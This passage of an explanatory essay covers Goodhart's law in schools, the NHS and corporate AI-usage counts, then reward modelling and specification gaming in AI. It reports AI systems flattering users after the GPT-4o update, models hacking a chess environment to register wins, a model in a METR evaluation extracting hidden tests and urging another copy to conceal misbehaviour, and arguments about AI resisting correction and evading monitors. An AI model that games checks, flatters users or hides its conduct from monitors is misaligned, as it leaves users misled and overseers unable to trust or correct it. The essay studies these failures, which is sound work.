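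Teachers also cheated more when they had stronger incentives to. After 1996, cheating rose in classes with low scores and stayed about the same in the others. In a class well below average, the two new policies together raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 1.1 percentage points. The average chance across all classes was 1.1%. Cheating rose even though the city didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years. Cheating was 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests.

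None of this shows that the policy did more harm than good. Jacob and Levitt cite several earlier studies suggesting that holding schools to account can raise achievement, and they didn't try to weigh that against the cheating. They also think proper safeguards could prevent most of this kind of cheating quite cheaply. Other tricks would be harder to stop, and Jacob and Levitt mention research on schools that gave children more calories on test days and schools that were more likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing.

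### Missed appointments in England

From 2001 the government gave each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a yearly star rating, based on about 50 kinds of target. It published the ratings, and managers who did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

The reported results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By early 2003, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

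According to official figures, 96% of patients left the emergency department within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their response times to bring them under eight minutes. In the altered records, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, instead of falling gradually as the minutes passed. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% in that category and others more than 50%.

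Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within the four-hour target. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. At least one hospital met a separate target, to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

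The clearest harm was at a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the real number was probably higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss.

A parliamentary committee made the eye cases public. Other problems came out through separate inspections and inquiries, because nobody checked the figures systematically. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 NHS organisations and found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Bevan and Hood call the lack of regular checks an "audit hole". They conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real.

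### Shorter waits than in Scotland

Scotland is a useful comparison because it also had a tax-funded health service and long waits for planned operations but, unlike England, didn't publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers' jobs over them. In England the longest permitted wait fell in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months in 2005.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waiting lists changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. They found that the share of patients on the list who had waited more than six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland. Six points was about a fifth of the original share. The share waiting more than a year fell proportionally more, by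 about 60%.

Three sets of data supported the same conclusion, including hospital discharge records that neither government used to check whether hospitals had met their targets. This matters because Scotland's published figures were misleading too, even though its targets were weaker. They made the waiting list look shorter by leaving out patients who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority, among others. In December 2002, nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the count without these patients was under 79,000. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but with the missing patients included, about 12% were, on average over the period.

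Part of England's improvement may have come from extra staff. When Propper and colleagues allowed for staffing, the estimated fall in six-month waits shrank from about six points to just under four in one dataset. They also couldn't separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the sanctions or of publishing each hospital's results.

The earlier study's data couldn't show whether care got worse in other ways. OHE (2016), a health economics research body, describes a follow-up study that found no decline in quality as measured by deaths and readmissions. But those measures would miss a patient who lost her sight while waiting for a follow-up appointment.

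Some waiting may also have moved to stages that the official figures didn't count. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009, which found that official waits fell a lot but total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer being assessed before they joined the official list. Propper and colleagues studied an earlier period, so both findings could be right.

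### Four hours and fewer deaths

The four-hour emergency target is a good test of whether people can game a measure and still do good. The target applied to every hospital in England, so there were no hospitals without it to compare. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead used the distortion that the target produced, a large spike in the number of patients whose stays ended at four hours.

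The researchers assumed that the four-hour target hadn't affected patients who left within three hours or stayed much longer than four. They used those patients to estimate how lengths of stay would have been distributed without the target. They concluded that the target had shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by an average of 59 minutes for those it moved from above four hours to below.

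If hospitals hurried sicker patients out before the four-hour deadline, the death rate among those who left just in time would rise even if the target harmed nobody. To avoid mistaking this rise for harm, Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate that the change in timing alone would produce and compared it with the actual rate. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower than expected, and deaths within a year were about 3% lower.

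The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three researchers worked, used this finding to estimate in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. The cost was roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, about what the NHS is usually willing to pay.

Hospitals did distort treatment to meet the target. Among affected patients, the share admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients received little treatment there, so hospitals seem to have admitted many of them to end the time counted against the target. Hospital costs for affected patients rose by about 5%.

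Gruber and colleagues also asked whether the faster care or the extra admissions had saved lives. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most serious conditions, and deaths fell most in this group, although the target didn't raise their admissions any more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but still reduced waits and deaths by about as much as usual. Both comparisons suggest that the faster care saved lives.

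The result depends on patients who just met the deadline being similar to those who just missed it. The two groups were similar in age and equally likely to have come by ambulance. Those who met it had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. But nobody has systematic data on waits from before the target, so Gruber and colleagues couldn't check their estimate against what happened without it.

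Other evidence partly supports emergency department waiting-time targets. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million patients in England. It found about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, although the patients who waited longest may have differed in other ways. Australia adopted similar four-hour targets. According to Open Forum, a large study there found less overcrowding but left it unclear whether fewer patients died.

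### Why some targets did more good than others

Targets in the English health service did both harm and good, sometimes through the same target. Some hospitals gamed the four-hour waiting target by keeping patients in ambulances, but hospitals across the country also treated people sooner and probably saved thousands of lives.

The cases differ in how easily someone could raise the number without doing the work. Changing six answers takes a teacher a few minutes, while teaching the same material may take weeks. Some hospitals also falsified their records, but the usual way to get patients out of an emergency department within four hours was to have a doctor see them sooner.

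A shorter wait is also good in itself for someone in pain, even if the treatment is no better. But a higher test score isn't worth much to a child who has learned nothing, and it may do harm if it stops her from getting extra lessons.

A measure's effect on the things it leaves out also matters. The four-hour target didn't cover deaths, but quicker treatment reduced them. In the eye clinic, new and returning patients needed the same appointments, so each extra new patient could take an appointment from someone who was already losing her sight. Managers could have foreseen this by asking where the extra appointments would come from.

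Starting from such long waits probably helped too. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, a later paper by Propper, Sutton and colleagues, suggests that targets may work where people largely agree that performance needs to improve. Few people would defend an 18-month wait for an operation. Pushing just as hard to cut a wait from three weeks to two would be riskier, because hospitals would already have made the easy reductions and would have to take the time from other patients.

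These explanations fit the cases, but they come from only a handful of studies that asked different questions. Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating and didn't estimate how much Chicago's children learned overall. Propper and colleagues looked for shorter waits, so they couldn't have detected the harm in the eye clinic. A researcher who looked for gains in Chicago and harm in England might have found a success in Chicago and a failure in England.

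### Treating the measure as the goal

A teacher who changes children's test answers knows that they haven't learned the material. But people can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and its goal. Suppose a hotel wants its guests to feel welcome and measures how fast they check in. A manager who comes to equate speed with welcome will hurry a guest who wants to ask where to eat. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because nobody has falsified anything.

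The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself, in experiments where people took the role of managers. *Lost in Translation* (2012) found more surrogation among people whose pay depended on a single measure than among those whose pay depended on several. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

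In an experiment, researchers can change how they pay people and keep the rest of the job the same, which is hard to do in a real company. But a short exercise about an imaginary firm can't show how common surrogation is at work or how long it lasts. It does suggest that Nguyen's value capture can begin without years of pressure, and that the hotel could counter it, for example by asking the manager to help decide what a good welcome is before giving him a number.

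### More code, but how much more use?

AI has made some of the things that companies count much easier to produce. Software is the best-studied case. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a "pull request", which colleagues review and either merge into the program or reject. They can revert a merged change if it causes trouble.

He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that they wrote pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate, while the shares later merged and reverted stayed flat. This is more encouraging than a rise in pull requests alone, because reviewers would probably have rejected or reverted a larger share if AI had just produced more bad code.

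The number of mistakes can grow even if the merge and revert rates stay flat. If developers used to submit 100 changes a month, of which colleagues merged 80 and reverted two, they would now submit 209, of which colleagues would merge about 167 and revert about four. Colleagues would also have about twice as much to review. If they coped by reading less carefully, the merge rate could stay the same while the code got worse, and some faults might not show up for months.

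Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use, rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

| What rises | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
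| Pull requests | Developers propose more changes | Whether anyone needed them |
| Share merged | Reviewers accept more of the changes | How carefully they read them |
| Releases | More versions reach the public | Whether the new versions are better |
| Downloads | More people or machines fetch the software | Whether it helps them |

One explanation is that programmers now write a lot of code that does little for anyone. Another is that writing code was never the slowest part of the job, and people still have to test the extra code, decide what to publish and find users. A third is that the benefits don't show up in downloads. A developer might use AI to fix a security fault, which protects existing users without attracting new ones. Companies also write a lot of software for their own staff, which nobody outside downloads.

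Downloads are a better measure of what users want than lines of code, but they don't settle whether software has improved either, because a million downloads can come from automated systems that fetch the same program every night. Finding out would take a study like the emergency department one, with evidence about what happened to the people who used the software.

### Counting how much people use AI

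A company that can't easily tell whether AI is helping may instead count how much its employees use it. In 2026 journalists reported that employees at Amazon and Meta had inflated their usage counts. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, as in Chicago, but the measure is even more weakly linked to the goal, because an accurate test score at least indicates some learning, while an accurate count of AI use shows only that someone used the tool.

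The count is also easy to raise. An employee could have an AI system summarise the same report fifty times and never read the summaries. The company would pay for the computing and might take the higher count as a sign that its staff had adopted the technology quickly. A few reported cases don't show how common this is, but it takes so little effort that managers should expect some of it wherever a high count helps someone's career.

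Inflated counts also make it harder to learn whether AI works. Suppose employees who use AI heavily finish 12 tasks a week and those who hardly use it finish 10. If half of the employees recorded as heavy users are only pretending, that group will average 11 tasks, and the company will see only half of the real benefit. It might then decide that AI isn't worth the money, or set a higher usage target and get more pretending.

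## How objectives are given to AI systems, and what has gone wrong

An employee who runs the same report through an AI tool fifty times knows that her employer wanted useful work, but an AI system learns this kind of thing only through training. Developers therefore have to give it a goal as well as a skill. They do this in stages, and at each stage they score a proxy for what they want.

### From examples to scores

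A language model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. If the next word is "doctor" and the model gave it a probability of 50%, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 90%, the penalty is about 0.11. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. Developers then repeat this with a smaller collection of good answers. At OpenAI, people or existing models write these answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

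After imitation comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people prefer. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and pick one. In the usual method, as Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*, the chance that they pick A depends on the difference between the two scores:

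P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. It can then score millions of answers that no rater has read.

A computer can check some work directly. If a model's task is to write a program that sorts a clinic's appointments, developers can run the program on 20 lists and reward the model when all 20 come out right. For qualities that no test can check, developers can write down criteria and have another model grade the answers. People then choose the criteria but don't have to judge every answer.

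| Source of the score | Underlying good | Proxy | How they can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | True and useful answers | Closeness to the example text | A mistake that many people make is a good prediction |
| Reward model | Answers that help people | Predicted choices of raters | Raters may like an answer that only sounds right, or the reward model may predict them badly |
| Automatic checks | Software that works | Passing the tests | A program can store the answers to the 20 test lists |
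| Graders with written criteria | Behaviour that fits the principle | The grader's verdict | An answer can contain the phrases the grader favours without the substance |

Developers usually combine several scores. The scores OpenAI lists measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice of scores and their weights shape how the model behaves, and that every score has its quirks.

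### A bad objective or a failure to learn it

When a trained system behaves badly, either the developers chose the wrong objective or the system didn't learn the right one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* separates the two with a standard decomposition from statistics, which splits the failure to learn into three parts.

Suppose a charity trains a system to pick out urgent messages from its clients. Some messages are ambiguous, so even the best possible rule would get 2% of future messages wrong. The best rule that a model of this size can represent gets 3% wrong, and the extra percentage point is the *approximation error*. The charity has only 5,000 old messages to train on, and the rule that fits those best gets 6% of future messages wrong, which adds three points of *estimation error*. Training stops before it finds that rule, and the finished system gets 7% wrong, which adds one point of *optimisation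 error*.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* says that none of the three can be negative, which isn't quite right about the last one, because a model that fits its examples less closely sometimes does better on new cases. But the paper is right that some error always remains in practice, so developers can't assume that a trained model does exactly what its objective rewards.

Suppose the charity never recorded which messages were urgent, so it trains the system to prioritize the kind that staff answered within an hour. Staff tended to reply fastest to the people they knew best. A system with none of the three errors would put those people first every time. A larger model, more messages and longer training would only make it copy the staff's habit more exactly, because the mistake is in the objective.

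One way to tell whether a failure comes from the objective or from what the system learned is to check how the bad behaviour scores on the objective. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the race. This behaviour scored well, so the objective was at fault. A vision model may learn to associate leaves with insects and then miss an insect on an unusual background. That mistake scores badly on the model's objective, so the fault lies in what the model learned.

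Reward models blur the distinction between a flawed objective and a failure to learn one. A reward model trained on too few examples of bad long answers may come to overrate long answers in general. It has then failed to learn what raters prefer, but its mistake becomes part of the objective for the language model that developers train on its scores.

### Pushing harder on a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reports the classic experiment on how the quality of answers changes as optimisation pressure on a reward model increases. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3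 billion parameters, as the proxies.

They then selected answers either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the "true" score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

The curves have a simple form. Let d stand for how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The true score R is then:

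Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how quickly answers improve at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors then lower the score. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
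| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

With these values, choosing the best of 22,000 answers is about as good as choosing the best of six, and choosing the best of 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues tested only up to 60,000 answers. They had derived the formula from runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results of the longer run well.

Ordinary noise in the proxy, like luck in the school scores, would slow the gains but not reverse them, so Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length when it no longer helps, if longer answers were usually better in its training data.

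Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. More surprisingly, a more capable model didn't exploit the proxy more. When the researchers optimised a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true score was about the same. But they compared only two sizes. They thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that are.

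The study's main weakness is that its "true" score comes from a large reward model. The study therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from the large one, but not how far either departs from people's judgments. If both models overrated confident answers, the experiment would have counted extra confidence as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

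Later work has extended the result without removing this weakness. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, finds that the same kind of curve describes these methods, so the problem persists even without a reward model.

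Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their "true" reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts, generated 600 answers to each, and trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

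√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far optimisation may move the model (d² in the earlier formulas). Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and could do harm.

The achievable gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model the data provide no information about any others. The most anyone can do is pick the best of those answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If we ignore how many of the compared answers are relevant to a particular prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 would take a trillion. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. If it also holds for human raters,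 collecting more ratings will be a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimize.

### An update that users liked

A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

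OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose Ruth has written a dull speech for a friend's wedding and asks the model for feedback. The table shows invented scores for an honest answer and a flattering one.

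| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Thumbs count for 10% | Thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Both signals are the same in the last two columns. The thumbs are also informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But giving them more weight is enough to make the flattering answer score higher, and training then makes flattery more common.

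OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ruth presses the button just after reading the answer, before she has given the speech. This is a milder form of the problem with her persuasive assistant.

Test results before release looked mostly good, but none of the tests measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a release over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even when the metrics look good.

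This case supports people who think no measure can replace judgement, since the testers' unease was a better guide than the numbers, but it is only one case. The testers were worried about tone and hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The explanation of the cause is also OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm came from using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

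### Passing the test without doing the task

Van Roy gives chess as a rare case where designers can write down exactly what they want, by scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and every other position as 0. That works for a program that can only move pieces. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues in which language models had to beat a chess engine. Once models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had worked out that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game to make it register a win.

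The objective was as clear as before. When a program could only make legal moves, every recorded win was a real one. The models could do more than make legal moves, and that was enough to make it possible to record a win without really winning.

Evaluators now face the same problem when they measure how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's interim submissions contained code to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

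The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator excludes those five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon under the first scoring method and within it under the other two.

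METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies on scores OpenAI supplied and a trend drawn from earlier models.

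These results come from tests of finished models, so they don't show what training had rewarded. A model that earned high scores in training by getting round automatic checks might well do the same in an evaluation, but METR's report doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. METR also thinks that the instructions and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Treating means as ends

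A reward can also go wrong by giving credit for things that people want only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little of this misplaced credit can produce the worst possible result. The paper's example has three abstract states, which can be illustrated with Arthur's life.

On most days nothing is on offer, and the day is worth 0 to him. On each of these days, a place on a coach trip has a one-in-50 chance of coming up. If one does, an AI assistant can help him the next day with the application form, which he hates, so that day is worth −1. The day after that, he can go on the trip, which is worth 100, and then he goes back to waiting. A full round takes 52 days on average and brings him 99 points, or about 1.9 a day.

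Suppose the developers, knowing that forms lead to trips, give the assistant 5 points for a day spent on the form. A full round now earns it 105 points in 52 days, or about 2 a day. But it can earn 5 a day by having Arthur fill in the form repeatedly and never take the trip. That makes his life worth −1 a day, and no other plan is worse. Even 2 points for the form would cause this, an error of only 3 points on a scale where the trip is worth 100.

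The error is so harmful in this example because Arthur can't reach the goal often and the assistant can repeat the unpleasant step as often as it likes. If places came up every five days on average, a full round would take seven days and earn the assistant 15 points a day. The assistant would then send Arthur on the trip, and the same mistake would do no harm.

Reward learning can introduce this mistake even when developers don't make it themselves. Suppose raters watch two short clips, one of Arthur finishing the form and one of him waiting at home. They prefer the first because they know a trip comes next. The usual method assumes they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of single steps, the learned reward will include everything the raters expect to follow. In Arthur's case, compared with a day of waiting, a day on the form would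 score about 95 points more and the trip itself only about 98 more.

In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward model. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder and get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there instead of getting the key. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious version, in which an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then slowly lengthen the time. A system that earned reward for each short success could keep asking for one more minute, because a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end.

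The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of mixing means with ends probably won't hold in real systems, and that getting stuck on a ladder is not catastrophic. One partial remedy is to reward progress towards a goal and take the reward back when progress is lost, so that staying in one place earns nothing. Researchers have known since 1999 how to do this without changing which plan is best. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed another partial remedy, a method of learning rewards that accounts for raters thinking ahead. But if real tasks are as sensitive as Arthur's, the method would have to separate means from ends almost perfectly.

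### Aligned for whom

People want different things, which the discussion of failures so far has ignored. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks this hides part of the problem. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system, as the agent, can fail because its objective is wrong or because its principals can't see what it is doing. It can also do exactly what one group wants while harming another. He concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks.

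His main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Nobody can observe all crime, so the software learns from arrests, which partly measure where the police have been. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 20 patrols work in the first and 10 in the second, and each patrol makes two arrests. The records will show 40 arrests in the first district and 20 in the second. Software that sends patrols in proportion to arrests will send 20 and 10 again, and next year's records will seem to confirm that choice. If it sends 25 of the 30 patrols to the first district because that one looks worse, the records will show 50 arrests there and 10 in the second.

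A police chief who wants more arrests per patrol may have no complaint, since every patrol still makes two arrests. Residents of the first district face more stops and searches than people elsewhere for no good reason, and better predictions of arrests wouldn't help them. They also have the least power to correct the data.

LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as AI systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which has the narrow task of predicting the shapes of proteins and whose answers few people have conflicting interests in. He presents his expectation as a claim about how alignment problems are structured, not as a theorem.

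Asking "for whom?" matters less in some of the other cases. Hardly anyone wants software that passes its tests but doesn't work, whether they wrote it, bought it or depend on it. The GPT-4o update falls in between. Many users liked the flattery when they read it, so the conflict was partly between what they wanted then and what would have served them later.

LaCroix also says that a model can't distinguish the proxy from the task it stands for, but this is less clear than it used to be. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the system had some representation of what its developers would object to.

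### From documented failures to catastrophe

AI systems can score well in ways their designers didn't intend, but it is disputed whether such failures will eventually become catastrophic. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that they probably will if developers keep optimising general-purpose systems without limit. It argues that objectives are always imperfect and models learn them imperfectly, so with enough optimisation, the gap between what developers intend and what models pursue will plausibly make further optimisation harmful. It also argues that capable systems will tend to acquire resources and keep themselves running, because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that they will therefore resist correction.

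The first step is well supported, but the second is weaker. Whether extreme optimisation helps or harms depends on how often very large errors occur, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* admits that nobody can measure this for a goal that nobody can write down. The paper still treats the harmful case as a plausible default. The lack of measurements doesn't show that the errors are of the dangerous kind, though it does prevent developers from showing that they aren't.

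Philosophers dispute the third step. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites work by David Thorstad, and by Southan, Ward and Semler, that questions whether capable systems must converge on goals such as self-preservation. It also cites a survey by Swoboda and colleagues that found popular arguments against catastrophic risk unconvincing. A system that cheats on a software task clearly has some unwanted tendencies, but this doesn't show that self-preservation is one of its goals. It might have cheated only because that was the quickest way to finish.

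Evidence about the last step, resistance to correction, is mixed. In 2026 developers reported several incidents of AI agents going outside their test environments. METR nevertheless found GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour partly reassuring, because its cheating and concealment were fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring had caught some of it. METR thought worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have been visible too.

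METR would become more worried if it detected much less misbehavior in future models. The number of detected incidents is also a measure, and developers have a strong incentive to reduce it. Suppose one model cheats in 100 runs and monitors catch 80 of them, while its successor also cheats in 100 but hides it better, so monitors catch only 10. This would look like a large improvement even though the models cheated equally often. METR says an evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

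The GPT-4o update had clearly failed by the Sunday after its release, and OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version. It could do so because people noticed the flattery and the model could not stop the company from replacing it. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on a system whose faults people don't notice or that can stop them from replacing it.

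## Whether holding back or changing the measure avoids the harm

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update once it noticed that things had got worse, even without a better measure of flattery. Neth thinks similar restraint may work more widely, because people may be able to use a proxy safely as long as they don't pursue it too hard.

In his example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone first raised the total and later lowered it. People who stopped at the peak would have gained from using the measure, even though it left out beauty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a similar case with five possible outputs. As the system shifts towards outputs that score higher on the proxy, the true reward rises from about 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. On this view, the harm comes from maximising the measure, not from measuring.

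A defender of maximising could answer that nobody has to write down a proxy. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she were maximising some function. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Neth replies that this result gives people very little guidance, since an AI system could be perfectly consistent and still kill everyone.

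### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes that people build the best proxy they can, pursue it until the underlying good starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. They need to know whether the good is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly. The method doesn't guarantee the best result, or even a gain, because the good might fall from the start.

Delays make this harder. Suppose a council pays a charity per visit, and the visits get shorter as the charity fits in more of them. The council's survey results arrive two years late. The table shows how much better off clients are than at the start if the charity increases its visits slowly, and if it does so twice as fast.

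| Year | Slow increase | Fast increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 24 | −24 |
| 7 | 21 | – |
| 8 | 16 | – |

With the slow increase, the first fall comes in year 6. The council learns of it in year 8, when clients have lost about a third of their gains. With the fast increase, the first fall comes in year 4, and by the time the council learns of it in year 6, clients are much worse off than before the programme began. The delay is two years in both cases, but the charity does more damage in that time with the fast increase.

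The good may also fall for reasons unrelated to the programme. If the bus company cuts its routes, clients may become lonelier even though the visits are helping, and the council might stop a good programme. A new bus route could also hide the harm done by a bad programme. The council could start the programme in half its districts and compare them with the rest, much as researchers compared England with Scotland. Nobody can make that comparison if an AI system reaches everyone at once.

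If nobody records something valuable, its loss may go unnoticed. Staff incident reports revealed that patients at the English eye clinic were losing their sight, but the waiting-time figures would never have shown it. People can also misjudge how their own lives are going. After her assistant had persuaded her that she preferred being alone, Ruth would have said in any survey that her life had improved. Even when people notice a problem, Neth points out, they may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on.

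### A stopping rule for reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that doesn't require observing the true reward. They represent each way an AI agent could behave as a point whose position records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction within it, so the agent scores higher the further its point moves in that direction.

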